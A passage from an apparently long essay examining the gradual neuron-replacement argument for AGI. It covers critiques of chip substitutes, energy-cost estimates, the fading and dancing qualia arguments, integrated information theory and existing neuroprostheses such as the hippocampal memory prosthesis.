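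Cao's evidence is strong against a chip that handles only spikes but weaker against artificial parts in general, because engineers can try to add each chemical influence, as they might with adenosine. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes a similar point about the "neuron doctrine", the view that spikes alone explain cognition. It says that rejecting the doctrine might only narrow down which algorithms would work. Cao answers that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes massive computation, and that enough such demands could make a simulation impossible in the time and space available.

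That is true of simulations that track individual atoms, but modellers seldom need that much detail. The ion channels that produce a spike are also proteins, yet modellers usually use a few equations to describe how easily current passes through thousands of them together, and they get realistic spikes without simulating a single protein. Experiments would have to show whether the same shortcut works for nitric oxide, lactate and the rest, and this is probably the most important empirical question for premise 2. If the concentration of a substance is enough to predict its effect, a chip can store the concentration as a number. If the effect depends on the detailed arrangement of molecules at each synapse, the chip would need far more computation.

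The chip's job would be harder still if neurons store memories in RNA, as part of a tiny digital computer inside each cell, as the psychologist C. R. Gallistel has suggested. A surgeon would then have to read out every cell's RNA before discarding the cell. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) finds no evidence of such computers and says that neurons communicate primarily through trains of spikes. But it allows that molecules in a neuron may record which other cells the neuron should connect to, and perhaps how strongly. A substitute would need that information to learn correctly.

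Chalmers's chips need transducers only where they meet living tissue, but each step of the conversion there adds delay, noise and energy loss. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of unconventional computing hardware, uses the name "transduction tax" for these effects of converting a chemical signal into a current, amplifying it, digitising it and turning the result back into an action.

### A wiring diagram leaves out too much

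Eric Mandelbaum uses some of the same biology to argue against whole-brain emulation. In *Everything and More* (2022), he disputes that a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, would be enough to reproduce a person's psychology. He writes that emulation appeals to futurists because it seems to need no conceptual breakthrough, since engineers would copy the components and their interactions without understanding how the brain produces intelligence.

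A connectome omits serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline, histamine and many neuropeptides. These neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm. In *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986, and Mandelbaum says they still have little idea what most of its connections do. Drugs and hormones also change people's moods, motives and behaviour, often without changing the wiring.

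Mandelbaum therefore argues that supporters of emulation face a choice. They can accept a biological theory of consciousness, in which case a copy in other hardware would lack experience. Or they can become "subneural functionalists", who hold that the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. The second option keeps emulation possible but removes its main attraction, because engineers would have to understand and copy much more. He thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term if they had to duplicate the brain molecule for molecule.

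He also answers people who want emulations only for their intelligence. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires, and on many theories a creature with no desires has no beliefs either. Such an upload could do large calculations, but nobody would know how to motivate it.

The case against relying on a wiring diagram is convincing, but a model can include more than the connectome without copying every molecule. For example, a subneural model could add the types of receptor at each synapse and the local concentration of each neuromodulator. The worry about motivation applies to a copy that leaves out the chemistry of motivation. If a substitute matches the tissue in everything that affects behaviour, the patient still gets up to make lunch, whatever philosophers call the cause. The piecemeal surgeon also has an advantage over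 someone who works from a dead brain's wiring, because the surgeon can measure how the living tissue responds to dopamine before replacing it.

### The price of a different material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta turns the dispute into one about cost. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she defines what it would take for a system's abilities to be *practically medium independent*. There are two conditions:

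- *Feasibility.* Some formal description of the system can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells.
- *Completeness.* The same description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that people have observed in the system.

"Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of the resources people have, without speculative technology. The metal disc in an analogue calculating machine can feasibly be replaced, since a rigid plastic disc would work as well. Microsoft Word could run on Charles Babbage's mechanical computer in principle, but not feasibly, because nobody could build one big and fast enough.

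According to Chirimuuta, today's artificial neural networks meet the feasibility condition, since people can build them, but fail the completeness condition. As models of brain areas, they at best roughly track the electrical signalling, and they leave out all the chemistry. They therefore learn at very different rates from animals, whose learning depends on chemical processes that the networks don't represent. A description that included every relevant molecule might be complete, but running it would not be feasible. The brain would be practically medium independent only if some description between these extremes satisfied both conditions.

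Chirimuuta expects that none does, for an evolutionary reason. If you signal with your forearm using a digital code of only two positions, the arm carries one bit. If you use the whole range of angles, it can carry many more, limited only by how finely an observer can tell the angles apart. But the richer code relies on the peculiarities of an arm, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a shoe. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured signalling that got as much as possible out of the cells already there. Most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions that need little energy, and neurons save spikes, which need more, for fast, long-distance messages. A system whose functions could easily move to another material would leave much of its own material's capacity unused, and evolution would have selected against that waste. Chirimuuta claims only that medium-independent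 signalling would have been far less efficient, not that brains are optimal.

It is a plausible account of why brains are so efficient. She also concludes that human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware. By human-like AGI she means a system that approximates the brain's algorithms and has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She leaves open the possibility that artificial networks could have, or already have, an alien kind of intelligence. But a replaced brain would be human-like in her sense, so her conclusion counts against the practical reading of premise 2.

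### Can engineers afford what evolution could not?

An argument that a method is unfeasible because it is inefficient must include an estimate of how inefficient it is. The brain had to evolve to run on food, fit inside a skull and be built from cells, whereas engineers can fill a warehouse with equipment and power it from the grid. A method hundreds of times less efficient than the brain's would have been fatal to an animal but might be a minor expense for a company.

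Chirimuuta's forearm example illustrates how little extra hardware a digital code can need. If an observer can distinguish 32 angles, the arm carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A digital code needs five arms to carry the same amount. The difference matters to an animal that has to grow its arms, but needing five times as many parts would not stop an engineer. The gap could be much larger where a material's physics performs a calculation with almost no extra resources, as when molecules diffuse and react, while a digital machine has to work through it step by step.

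She cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts. Her source gives the difference as up to six orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of about 120,000, or roughly five orders of magnitude. At an illustrative price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running the cluster costs $200 an hour. The table applies the same price to artificial brains that use various multiples of 17 watts.

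| Energy use compared with a brain | Power | Electricity cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 170 kilowatts | $17 |
| 1 million times | 17 megawatts | $1,700 |
| 1 billion times | 17 gigawatts | $1.7 million |
| 1 trillion times | 17 terawatts | $1.7 billion |

At 10,000 times the brain's power consumption, electricity would cost about as much as a low-paid worker. At a million times, the system would be far too expensive for ordinary work, but somebody could still build one to show it was possible. A billion times would take the output of about seventeen large nuclear reactors, and a trillion times would take close to all the energy humanity uses. We can't tell from the evolutionary argument which row applies. Estimates of the computing power needed for a whole brain differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail they include. Chirimuuta leaves the calculation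 for chemical signalling in even a single circuit to future work.

Her evidence about cost is weaker than her conclusion requires. She observes that networks of very simple artificial neurons, at the scale of a brain, are already too expensive for all but the richest technology companies, and infers that adding biological detail would make them physically impossible. But some companies can afford these networks, and their high cost doesn't show that more detailed ones are physically impossible. Speed is also a constraint. Extra machines can share the work of simulating many neurons, but they help less when each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before, so a very detailed model might run too slowly however much money was spent on it.

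She thinks that if she is right about digital hardware, the only feasible path to human-like AGI is through synthetic biology and artificial life, which she considers unrealistic for now. Parts grown from engineered living cells might still count as artificial. Premise 2 would then still hold, but the result would look little like the silicon brain in the thought experiment.

### How complicated is the useful part?

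Other philosophers think the material matters less. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose position Chirimuuta describes and opposes, distinguishes two ways in which a function can have several realisers. A mousetrap can be made of many things, but it needs certain physical properties because it has to act on a mouse. A computation only needs materials with enough distinguishable states. Piccinini holds that neural processes are computations in this sense, and with Neal Anderson he points to the success of artificial networks in modelling the visual system. Zoe Drayson (2025) adds that listing the physical properties neurons use does not refute this view. She argues that these properties affect how a brain carries out a computation, just as conductivity does in a laptop, but that the computation itself is a formal pattern that other materials could implement.

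Chirimuuta replies that brains, unlike digital computers, were never designed to implement a formal system. Neuroscientists build computational models by leaving details out, and a model's existence does not show that the omitted details were irrelevant. Even if the brain does implement a formal system, running that system on other hardware might take a data centre the size of Asia. Drayson's point therefore supports premise 2 in principle, for anyone who accepts that thinking is computation, but does not address how much hardware emulation would need. A substitute neuron in a half-living brain is partly like Piccinini's mousetrap, though he may not have intended the comparison, because it has to catch and release particular molecules.

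Steven Byrnes gives a more practical reply in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He agrees that brains probably work in ways that are hopelessly hard to decipher. One of his reasons is a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to design a circuit on a programmable chip. The resulting circuit used just 37 logic gates, in ways no engineer would have chosen. It relied on electrical quirks of the hardware, and the same design behaved differently on a chip that was supposed to be identical. The evolutionary process had exploited its material as Chirimuuta describes. Yet the circuit's task was to tell two tones apart, which a short program can do on any computer.

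Byrnes argues more generally that however complicated a brain circuit's mechanism is, the useful part of how its outputs depend on its inputs can't be that complicated. He reasons that this part is useful only because it exploits some regularity in the world, and that people can understand such regularities and write code for them. His favourite example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. After decades of work, neuroscientists still can't fully explain how it functions, but it produces an oscillation, which Byrnes can write in a single line of Python.

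The line of Python would be a poor replacement for a lobster's ganglion, though. The work Mandelbaum cites shows that neuromodulators change the frequency and timing of rhythms like these, so an equivalent would have to change its rhythm in response to the same chemicals. That relation is more complicated than a plain oscillation, but it may still be far simpler than the mechanism that produces it. Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks evolved instincts are located. An instinct might help in 500 situations that ancestral humans met and do harm in 499 others, with no simple rule to describe it.

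His claim also supports AGI better than it supports replacement. A programmer building an intelligence can keep the useful part of a circuit and discard the rest, but a surgeon who does this may discard something the neighbouring tissue relies on. A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would preserve someone's personality. Byrnes's approach would suit larger parts better than single neurons, because a region with one recognisable job has a function we can identify, while a single neuron's contribution may make sense only together with thousands of others.

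Some work in neuroscience supports simplification. Chirimuuta notes that Arkhipov and colleagues (2018) found that an extremely simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Brains also keep working while their molecules wear out and their cells change. In a 2018 review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compared this to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape although its air is constantly replaced, and suggested that the patterns that matter might be visible only at a level above individual cells. Cao is less sure that such a level exists in a form that other materials could share. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities, such as object recognition, under restricted conditions, but has doubts about reproducing the whole range of mental life. Premise 2 covers every part, so success with a few capacities would not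 establish it.

### Imitations of single neurons

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how hard it is to imitate a neuron in software. They started with a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites. They then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output for many patterns of input, including the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well, and one widely shared summary put the total at about 1,000 artificial neurons for a single biological one. The trained network also did well on inputs quite unlike those it had learned from.

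Much of the difficulty came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to copy it. NMDA receptors sit at synapses and respond more strongly to a chemical signal when the cell's voltage is already raised, so the effects of different inputs interact. So Cao is right that molecular details shape what a neuron does, but a network with no chemistry reproduced these receptors' effect. The experiment is seriously limited as evidence for premise 2, because the network copied a model rather than a living neuron. The model's synapses did not learn, and anything the modellers had left out, such as glia and most chemical signals, was also missing from the copy.

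*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a 1991 analogue circuit by Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neocortical neuron, though its voltages were about ten times too large. Many early silicon neurons were cruder. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) notes that the simpler designs did not reproduce the precise shape of biological spikes, and that some had response speeds fixed during manufacture, so they couldn't be tuned to a particular cell afterwards.

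In 2019 Alain Nogaret's group at the University of Bath came closer to copying real cells. They recreated ion channels on silicon chips and set each channel's properties from recordings of living neurons. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* reported that the chips mimicked two types of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and one that helps control breathing. The team found that the chips responded almost identically to the living cells over a wide range of injected currents. *A New Silicon Chip Might One Day Replace Damaged Brain Cells* (Orlando, 2019) described this as a match in electrical activity. An injected current bypasses the synapses, so the comparison did not test how a chip would handle thousands of separate chemical inputs, or whether it would learn as the cell does. The group was still developing silicon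 synapses to connect the chips.

Some newer devices do respond to chemicals. In 2020 Keene and colleagues joined an organic electronic device directly to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine lastingly changed how well the device conducted, much as learning changes a synapse. In 2025 Fu and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron from bacterial protein nanowires that matched living neurons in signal size, energy per spike and timing. They also linked it to chemical sensors that changed its firing, and to living cells whose signals it could respond to in real time. These devices are an answer to Cao on a very small scale, because they respond to only one or two substances, while a neuron responds to dozens.

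The most recent work is partly a search for better materials than silicon. *Beyond Silicon* describes silicon devices as brittle and poorly suited to salty biological surroundings. Some of the alternatives compute with nucleic acids directly in body fluids, which avoids the overhead of converting chemical signals into electrical ones, and synthetic biological versions could repair themselves. But such devices would be much closer to living cells than Pylyshyn's integrated circuits were.

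## Would the result have a mind, and does the argument need one?

The replacement argument concludes that an artificial system could have human abilities. It is easy to read a further conclusion into it, that the system would also be conscious. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have a headache. Human abilities follow from the four premises set out earlier, because the definition of AGI mentions only what a system can do. Consciousness also depends on premises 1 to 3, but it needs a different final premise:

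5. A system that works like a conscious brain, in enough detail, is itself conscious.

Chalmers defends a slightly stronger claim, the *principle of organisational invariance*, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have exactly the same kinds of experience, whatever they are made of. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his essay on the singularity, he explains why such a claim needs its own argument. We might be able to work out everything about how a system behaves and functions, and therefore whether it is intelligent, from complete knowledge of its physical structure. But that knowledge doesn't seem to settle whether the system has experiences, and nobody has a "consciousness meter" to check.

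Experience matters to the argument for AGI only if losing it would change what the system does, and premises 2 and 3 already rule out any change in behavior. For example, a substitute that felt no pain and so left your hand on a hot stove would not be functionally equivalent to what it replaced.

### Searle's patients

Searle told his own replacement story in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), and the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes it at length in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993). In the story, your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind, so doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. The deterioration continues, and the doctors add chips until they have replaced your whole brain. Searle describes three possible outcomes. In the first, your mental life carries on as before, which he considers logically possible but "empirically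 absurd". In the second, your experience shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays normal. You might hear your own voice say that you see a red object when you can see nothing, and be unable to stop it. In the third, your thoughts and feelings continue, but you gradually lose the power to act on them, until the doctors conclude that you are dead.

Only the paralysed patient threatens the argument for AGI, because in that case the chips fail to produce the right behaviour. Chalmers sets the case aside because his principle applies only to systems that keep their organisation, but if it happened, premise 2 or premise 3 would be false. The patient who loses experience but behaves normally does not threaten the argument, since the brain made of chips still talks, calculates and learns.

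Searle concludes from the patient who behaves normally that the chips copied some of the brain's input-output functions but not its conscious mental life. Dennett replies that this doesn't follow, because a new consciousness might be taking over the patient's body as the original one fades, with the same name, memories and skills. The words the patient hears would then be the new consciousness's own. Neither brain measurements nor the patient's own point of view could reveal whether this had happened, so the story is compatible with the chips being conscious.

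Chalmers objects that Searle's patient could not have the horrified thought "I'm going blind". If every chip does its job, the remaining neurons behave exactly as they would in a healthy brain, so nothing in their activity could be that new thought, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute it to the chips. Anyone who keeps the brain's function fixed therefore has to imagine a patient who loses experience without noticing.

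### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*. Chalmers's fading-qualia argument assumes that a perfect silicon duplicate could lack them, and tries to show that this leads somewhere unbelievable:

1. Suppose a silicon system, Robot, has exactly the functional organisation of a conscious person but no experience.
2. There is then a series of brains leading from the person to Robot, each with one more neuron replaced. Function stays fixed throughout, so everyone in the series has the same dispositions to speak and act.
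3. Somewhere in the series, experience disappears, either at a single swap or gradually over many.
4. If it disappears at a single swap, replacing one neuron can switch off a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
5. If it fades gradually, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences and is completely wrong about them.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

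Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains about a noise that he hears only as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache when he feels only a mild twinge. He is rational and attentive, and his brain processes information as well as anyone's. Chalmers observes that in familiar cases experience and function fade together. A person who is nodding off, for example, does not insist on being wide awake. Some blind people sincerely deny that they are blind, but Chalmers attributes this to damaged reasoning, which Joe does not have.

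Ned Block disputes that Joe is healthy. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen reports that Block thinks Joe's introspection is misfiring badly. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is intact assumes that only function matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen finds this objection understandable, but he thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the fading qualia argument.

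Holding function fixed also means that we can't test the argument by asking the patient, because Joe would give the same answers whether or not his experience had faded. Chalmers expects that when friends and relatives with partly replaced brains behave normally, few people will seriously believe that they lack consciousness. He is probably right about what people will believe, but both sides predict the same reports, so the reports aren't evidence for either. Moravec's button has the same limitation, since a patient who feels no difference on pressing it has learned that the program works and perhaps nothing about whether experience has changed. The reports would, however, be excellent evidence for premises 2 and 3.

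### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from the original person's. Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The fading argument can't exclude this, because someone halfway through the replacement could see an intermediate colour and still be right about which things look alike. Chalmers's dancing-qualia argument is meant for this case.

Suppose you see an apple as red and your silicon duplicate sees it as blue. Between the two is a series of brains with 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of their parts replaced. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so some neighbouring pair of brains must have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon builds a silicon version of the tenth of the brain in which that pair differs and installs it beside the living tissue, with a switch that decides which of the two is connected. Flipping the switch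 changes the colour you see, so flipping it back and forth makes the colours "dance" before your eyes. But your functional organisation is the same in either position, so you notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes. He adds that the molecules of a living brain change constantly, so if experience depended on such details, your own qualia could be dancing now.

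He keeps the replaced portion small because, if the switch changed half the brain, someone could say that flipping it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice anything. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, think a similar problem arises even with a small swap. They accuse Chalmers of confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. In their version, a man called Bob has a living visual cortex and a silicon one. The system with the living cortex is CarboBob, who sees red, and the system with the silicon one is SiliBob, who sees blue. To notice the change, SiliBob would have to compare his blue with CarboBob's red.

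He can't do that if, as van Heuveln and colleagues argue, remembering a colour reuses some of the machinery that produced the original experience. SiliBob has only the silicon machinery for colour, so he remembers the apple as blue too and has no change to report. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) also rejects the argument in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, because he doesn't find it at all absurd that introspection could miss a real difference in experience.

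The point about memory seems to remove most of the absurdity from the dancing case, and Mogensen notes that Chalmers now regards the fading argument as the stronger of the two. In the fading case, memory explains only part of Joe's error. If his memories of red had paled along with his vision, he would naturally think the uniforms as bright as ever. But he also claims to see many shades of red side by side when he experiences far fewer, and faulty memory can't explain a mistake about his present experience.

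In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2018) takes a position between identical experience and no experience. He thinks a simulated brain would have experiences with the same structure as the original's but a different "texture", like a 35mm film transferred to a digital format. He too expects that the simulation would not remember what being the original felt like. His case relies on the view that every physical system has some experience, so it won't persuade readers who reject that view.

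### Biological theories

Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for instance, links consciousness to the processes that keep an organism alive. Someone with this view can respond to the replacement story by agreeing with Cao that probably nothing but living tissue could do everything a neuron does. That would undermine premise 2, and the argument would not show that the result has human abilities or consciousness. Alternatively, they can grant that the chips do the neurons' job but deny that the result has any experience, which does not affect the argument for AGI.

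Mogensen shows how the denial of experience can be consistent, without taking a stand on whether such chips are possible. He supposes that a vivid experience is a certain pattern of activity across the brain, in the way that water is H₂O and not just any drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same and only the material changes. It is vague how much living tissue a system needs before its activity counts as brain activity, so for part of the series there is no fact about whether Joe is conscious. Mogensen compares this with gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. For a while it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of somebody else. In the same way, Joe never definitely has a faint experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

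Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, there must be a single swap at which Joe's experience ends. Mogensen thinks they can accept this too. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, more faintly each time, the sentence describes equally bright socks until it is too faint to read. A brain could likewise keep supporting a vivid experience until one last change left it unable to support any.

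Mogensen's response needs a strong assumption about how experience is put together. If the surgeon replaced all the neurons for vision first, you might expect Joe to go on hearing but lose his visual experience without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen proposes that each part of an experience exists only as part of the whole, so the living neurons for hearing produce no experience by themselves. Oddly, this means that although a person who loses the visual cortex to a stroke can still hear, fitting a working silicon replacement could, on his account, make it indeterminate whether that person heard anything at all.

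Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also find it hard to see how there could be no fact about whether someone is conscious. Mogensen answers that a sharp line between conscious and unconscious organisms is incredible, because life evolved gradually from single cells to people. This is a reasonable defence of vagueness, but Searle can't use it, because he describes consciousness as an on/off switch in a passage that Dennett quotes. Mogensen also starts from a biological theory and shows that the fading argument doesn't refute it, which gives no new reason to believe the theory.

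### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason to expect experience to disappear. Murray Shanahan describes and criticises the theory in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Feedback loops raise Φ because they make what the system does next depend on its own internal state. A system without feedback has a Φ of zero, even if it does the same job as a system with feedback. The theory also holds that a system is conscious only if none of its parts has a higher Φ than the whole.

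A living brain is full of feedback loops, so it should have a high Φ. In an ordinary computer, each transistor responds to only a tiny fraction of the others, whatever program is running. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore expect a computer to break up into many small units, each with very little Φ. They conclude that a computer simulating every neuron and synapse in a person's brain could behave just like the person and feel nothing. If surgeons moved the neurons into such a computer one at a time, Φ would fall and experience would fade.

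This verdict depends on the hardware. Shanahan has to set up his thought experiment so that the brain's physical connections disappear along with its neurons. Tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's inputs to an external computer and pass the results back to the living cells. Once two connected neurons are both in the computer, the link between them is software too. If the substitutes were instead separate chips inside the skull, wired together as the neurons had been, the feedback loops would survive and Φ might stay high. Even then, a chip with a higher Φ than the whole network would prevent the network from being conscious. The theory therefore counts against ordinary computers much more clearly than against artificial brains in general.

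Shanahan's objection imagines that robots replace Tononi's whole brain without his knowledge, leaving a Twin Tononi who behaves exactly as he would have. Twin Tononi still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of what is in his head. He could refuse to believe the scan, accept that he has no experiences, or give up the claim that digital brains can't be conscious. Tononi and Koch write that consciousness is the one fact a person can be absolutely certain of, and Twin Tononi has the same convictions, so Shanahan expects him to give up the claim about digital brains. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin is mistaken. But the same chain of causes leads each of them to say that he is conscious, and Φ plays no part in it, since people don't measure Φ before saying they are in pain. Shanahan asks why the original's claim should be any better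 justified than the twin's.

A defender could answer that Tononi knows he is conscious because he is having experiences, whatever causes him to say so. He could then be certain himself, but nobody else could treat his words as evidence that he is conscious. Searle's view has the same difficulty, as does any view on which two people can function identically while only one is conscious.

Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to have his brain switched to digital form, be tortured, and have the memory erased before the switch back to living neurons. According to the theory, Tononi would feel nothing, yet Shanahan doubts that even its most committed supporter would take the offer. This argument is less persuasive, because someone 99% sure of the theory could sensibly refuse to accept a 1% chance of real agony for $10,000.

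Shanahan would keep Φ as a measure that scientists can test on people and animals, rather than reject the theory altogether. He would wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious. Tononi and Koch concede that the simulated brain they describe is behaviourally indistinguishable from a person. This matters for the replacement argument because such a brain is an AGI even if it feels nothing.

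### Would it be the same person?

A perfect duplicate of you, made while you were still alive, would have your organisation and the same kinds of experience, but it would not be you. Chalmers points out that survival is therefore a separate question from consciousness. Many people think that a patient could survive gradual replacement but that scan-and-copy would kill the original and create someone else. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two procedures are equivalent by comparing both with a third, in which every neuron is replaced in place at the same instant. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and from scan-and-copy in how far the new brain is from the old one. At 1,000 neurons a second, gradual replacement takes about 1,000 days, and they see no plausible speed above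 which the patient would die rather than survive. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters even for a tree, which survives the slow replacement of its parts but not the replacement of every cell at once. He explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. Slow replacement preserves much of this connection, while sudden replacement preserves little or none.

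None of this affects whether AGI is feasible. Wiley and Koene stipulate that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, so the two brains would have the same abilities whoever they belonged to. Even if the patient died during the operation and the new brain belonged to someone else with the same memories, it would still be an artificial system that could do the patient's job.

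## Which parts of a brain have been replaced so far?

Nobody has yet removed a region of a brain and fitted an artificial one that does its job. The closest attempts are a few experimental devices that stood in for one connection in the hippocampus or one reflex in the cerebellum, with the original tissue still in place. Many people do live with neuroprostheses, which are devices connected to the nervous system that restore or take over some of its function. These devices do four main jobs:

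- *Supplying input.* Cochlear and retinal implants turn sound or light into electrical signals that the nervous system can use.
- *Reading output.* Movement and speech interfaces record brain activity and turn it into text, for example, or the motion of a robot arm.
- *Adjusting activity.* Deep brain stimulation sends pulses into a region to change how it behaves.
- *Standing between two brain areas.* The device records signals from one area, computes what the tissue in between would have computed, and passes the result to the next area.

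Only a device placed between two brain areas replaces a central part of the brain, and this kind of device is also the hardest to design. Song, Harway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* that such a device deals with brain signals at both ends, while a sensory or motor device has the outside world at one end. An engineer can check a retinal implant by showing the patient a letter, but it is much less obvious how to check that a pattern of spikes deep in the brain carries the right information.

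### Eyes and hands

The PRIMA retinal implant is a wireless chip for people whose light-sensing cells have died. It sits under the retina and has 378 pixels, which turn near-infrared light into currents that stimulate bipolar cells, the cells that normally receive signals from the light-sensing cells. In its 2025 trial, some participants reached a visual acuity of 20/42 and recovered some ability to read, according to He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*. An acuity of 20/42 means reading from 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read from 42. The participants used a zoom that enlarges the image before it reaches the implant, so the figure measures the whole system rather than the chip alone.

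The older Argus II implant has 60 electrodes and mainly stimulates ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain. Its best recorded acuity was 20/1262. PRIMA has more pixels and uses zoom, but He and colleagues also say that implants under the retina produce more natural vision because they preserve more of the retina's processing. On this account, part of PRIMA's advantage comes from replacing less of the eye.

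On the output side, a participant in an experiment by Xu and colleagues used electrodes in the brain to control a robot arm that wrote 1,000 Chinese characters with 91.1% accuracy. The participant's brain still planned the strokes, and the device replaced the route from the brain to the hand. Speech interfaces similarly decode the brain activity behind intended speech into text or a synthetic voice.

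A system by Lorach and colleagues records from the cortex and stimulates the lower spinal cord in real time, and it has allowed independent walking. The injury it bridges is mostly a break in the connection between the two. The device restores that connection, but living tissue on both sides still does much of what walking requires.

### Pulses that adjust living tissue

Deep brain stimulation reaches central parts of the brain without replacing them. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, explain that it shifts the balance of activity in a network rather than supplying particular information. Doctors have used it to treat Parkinson's disease for thousands of patient-years. Its record in memory disorders is much weaker. A trial in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease tested stimulation of the fornix, a bundle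 of fibres connected to the hippocampus. The trial missed its main goal, although patients aged 65 or over may have benefited.

Even similar stimulation can have opposite effects. *Memory Prosthesis* (Cutsuridis, 2019) describes one study in which stimulating the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, at 50 pulses per second improved spatial memory, and another in which pulses at the same rate made it worse.

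Some newer systems, called closed-loop systems, monitor the brain to decide when to stimulate it. Ezzyat and colleagues trained a program on recordings from 25 epilepsy patients to recognise activity that preceded poor recall. Recall improved most when stimulation arrived during periods of poor memory function. Such a system only helps living tissue do its job and doesn't compute the tissue's output.

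### A model of one connection

The most developed attempt to replace a central part of the brain is the hippocampal memory prosthesis. Theodore Berger's group at the University of Southern California developed it with Sam Deadwyler, Robert Hampson and others at Wake Forest in North Carolina. The hippocampus is essential for forming new long-term memories of events. Signals arrive from the entorhinal cortex and pass through the dentate gyrus, then an area called CA3, then one called CA1, before leaving the hippocampus. The prosthesis covers the step from CA3 to CA1:

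1. Electrodes record the spikes of neurons in CA3.
2. A multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model uses these spikes to predict when neurons in CA1 should fire.
3. Electrodes in CA1 deliver electrical pulses in the predicted pattern.

The version of the model that Song and colleagues describe contains one unit for each recorded CA1 neuron and works in steps of 2 milliseconds. At each step, a unit adds up three quantities:

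w = u + a + ε

It fires if w reaches a threshold θ. The *feedforward* term u is the combined effect of CA3 spikes from the past two seconds:

u(t) = k₀ + Σₙ Σ_τ k₁⁽ⁿ⁾(τ) xₙ(t − τ) + Σₙ Σ_τ₁ Σ_τ₂ k₂⁽ⁿ⁾(τ₁, τ₂) xₙ(t − τ₁) xₙ(t − τ₂)

Here xₙ(t) is 1 if CA3 neuron n fired at step t and 0 if it didn't. The constant k₀ is the value of u when there is no input. The function k₁ gives the effect of a single spike that arrived τ steps ago, and k₂ adjusts for pairs of spikes from the same neuron, because two spikes close together can have more or less than twice the effect of one.

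The *feedback* term a is the after-effect of the unit's own earlier spikes y:

a(t) = Σ_τ h(τ) y(t − τ)

For example, it can make the unit less likely to fire again straight away, as happens in a real neuron. The last term, ε, is random noise, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

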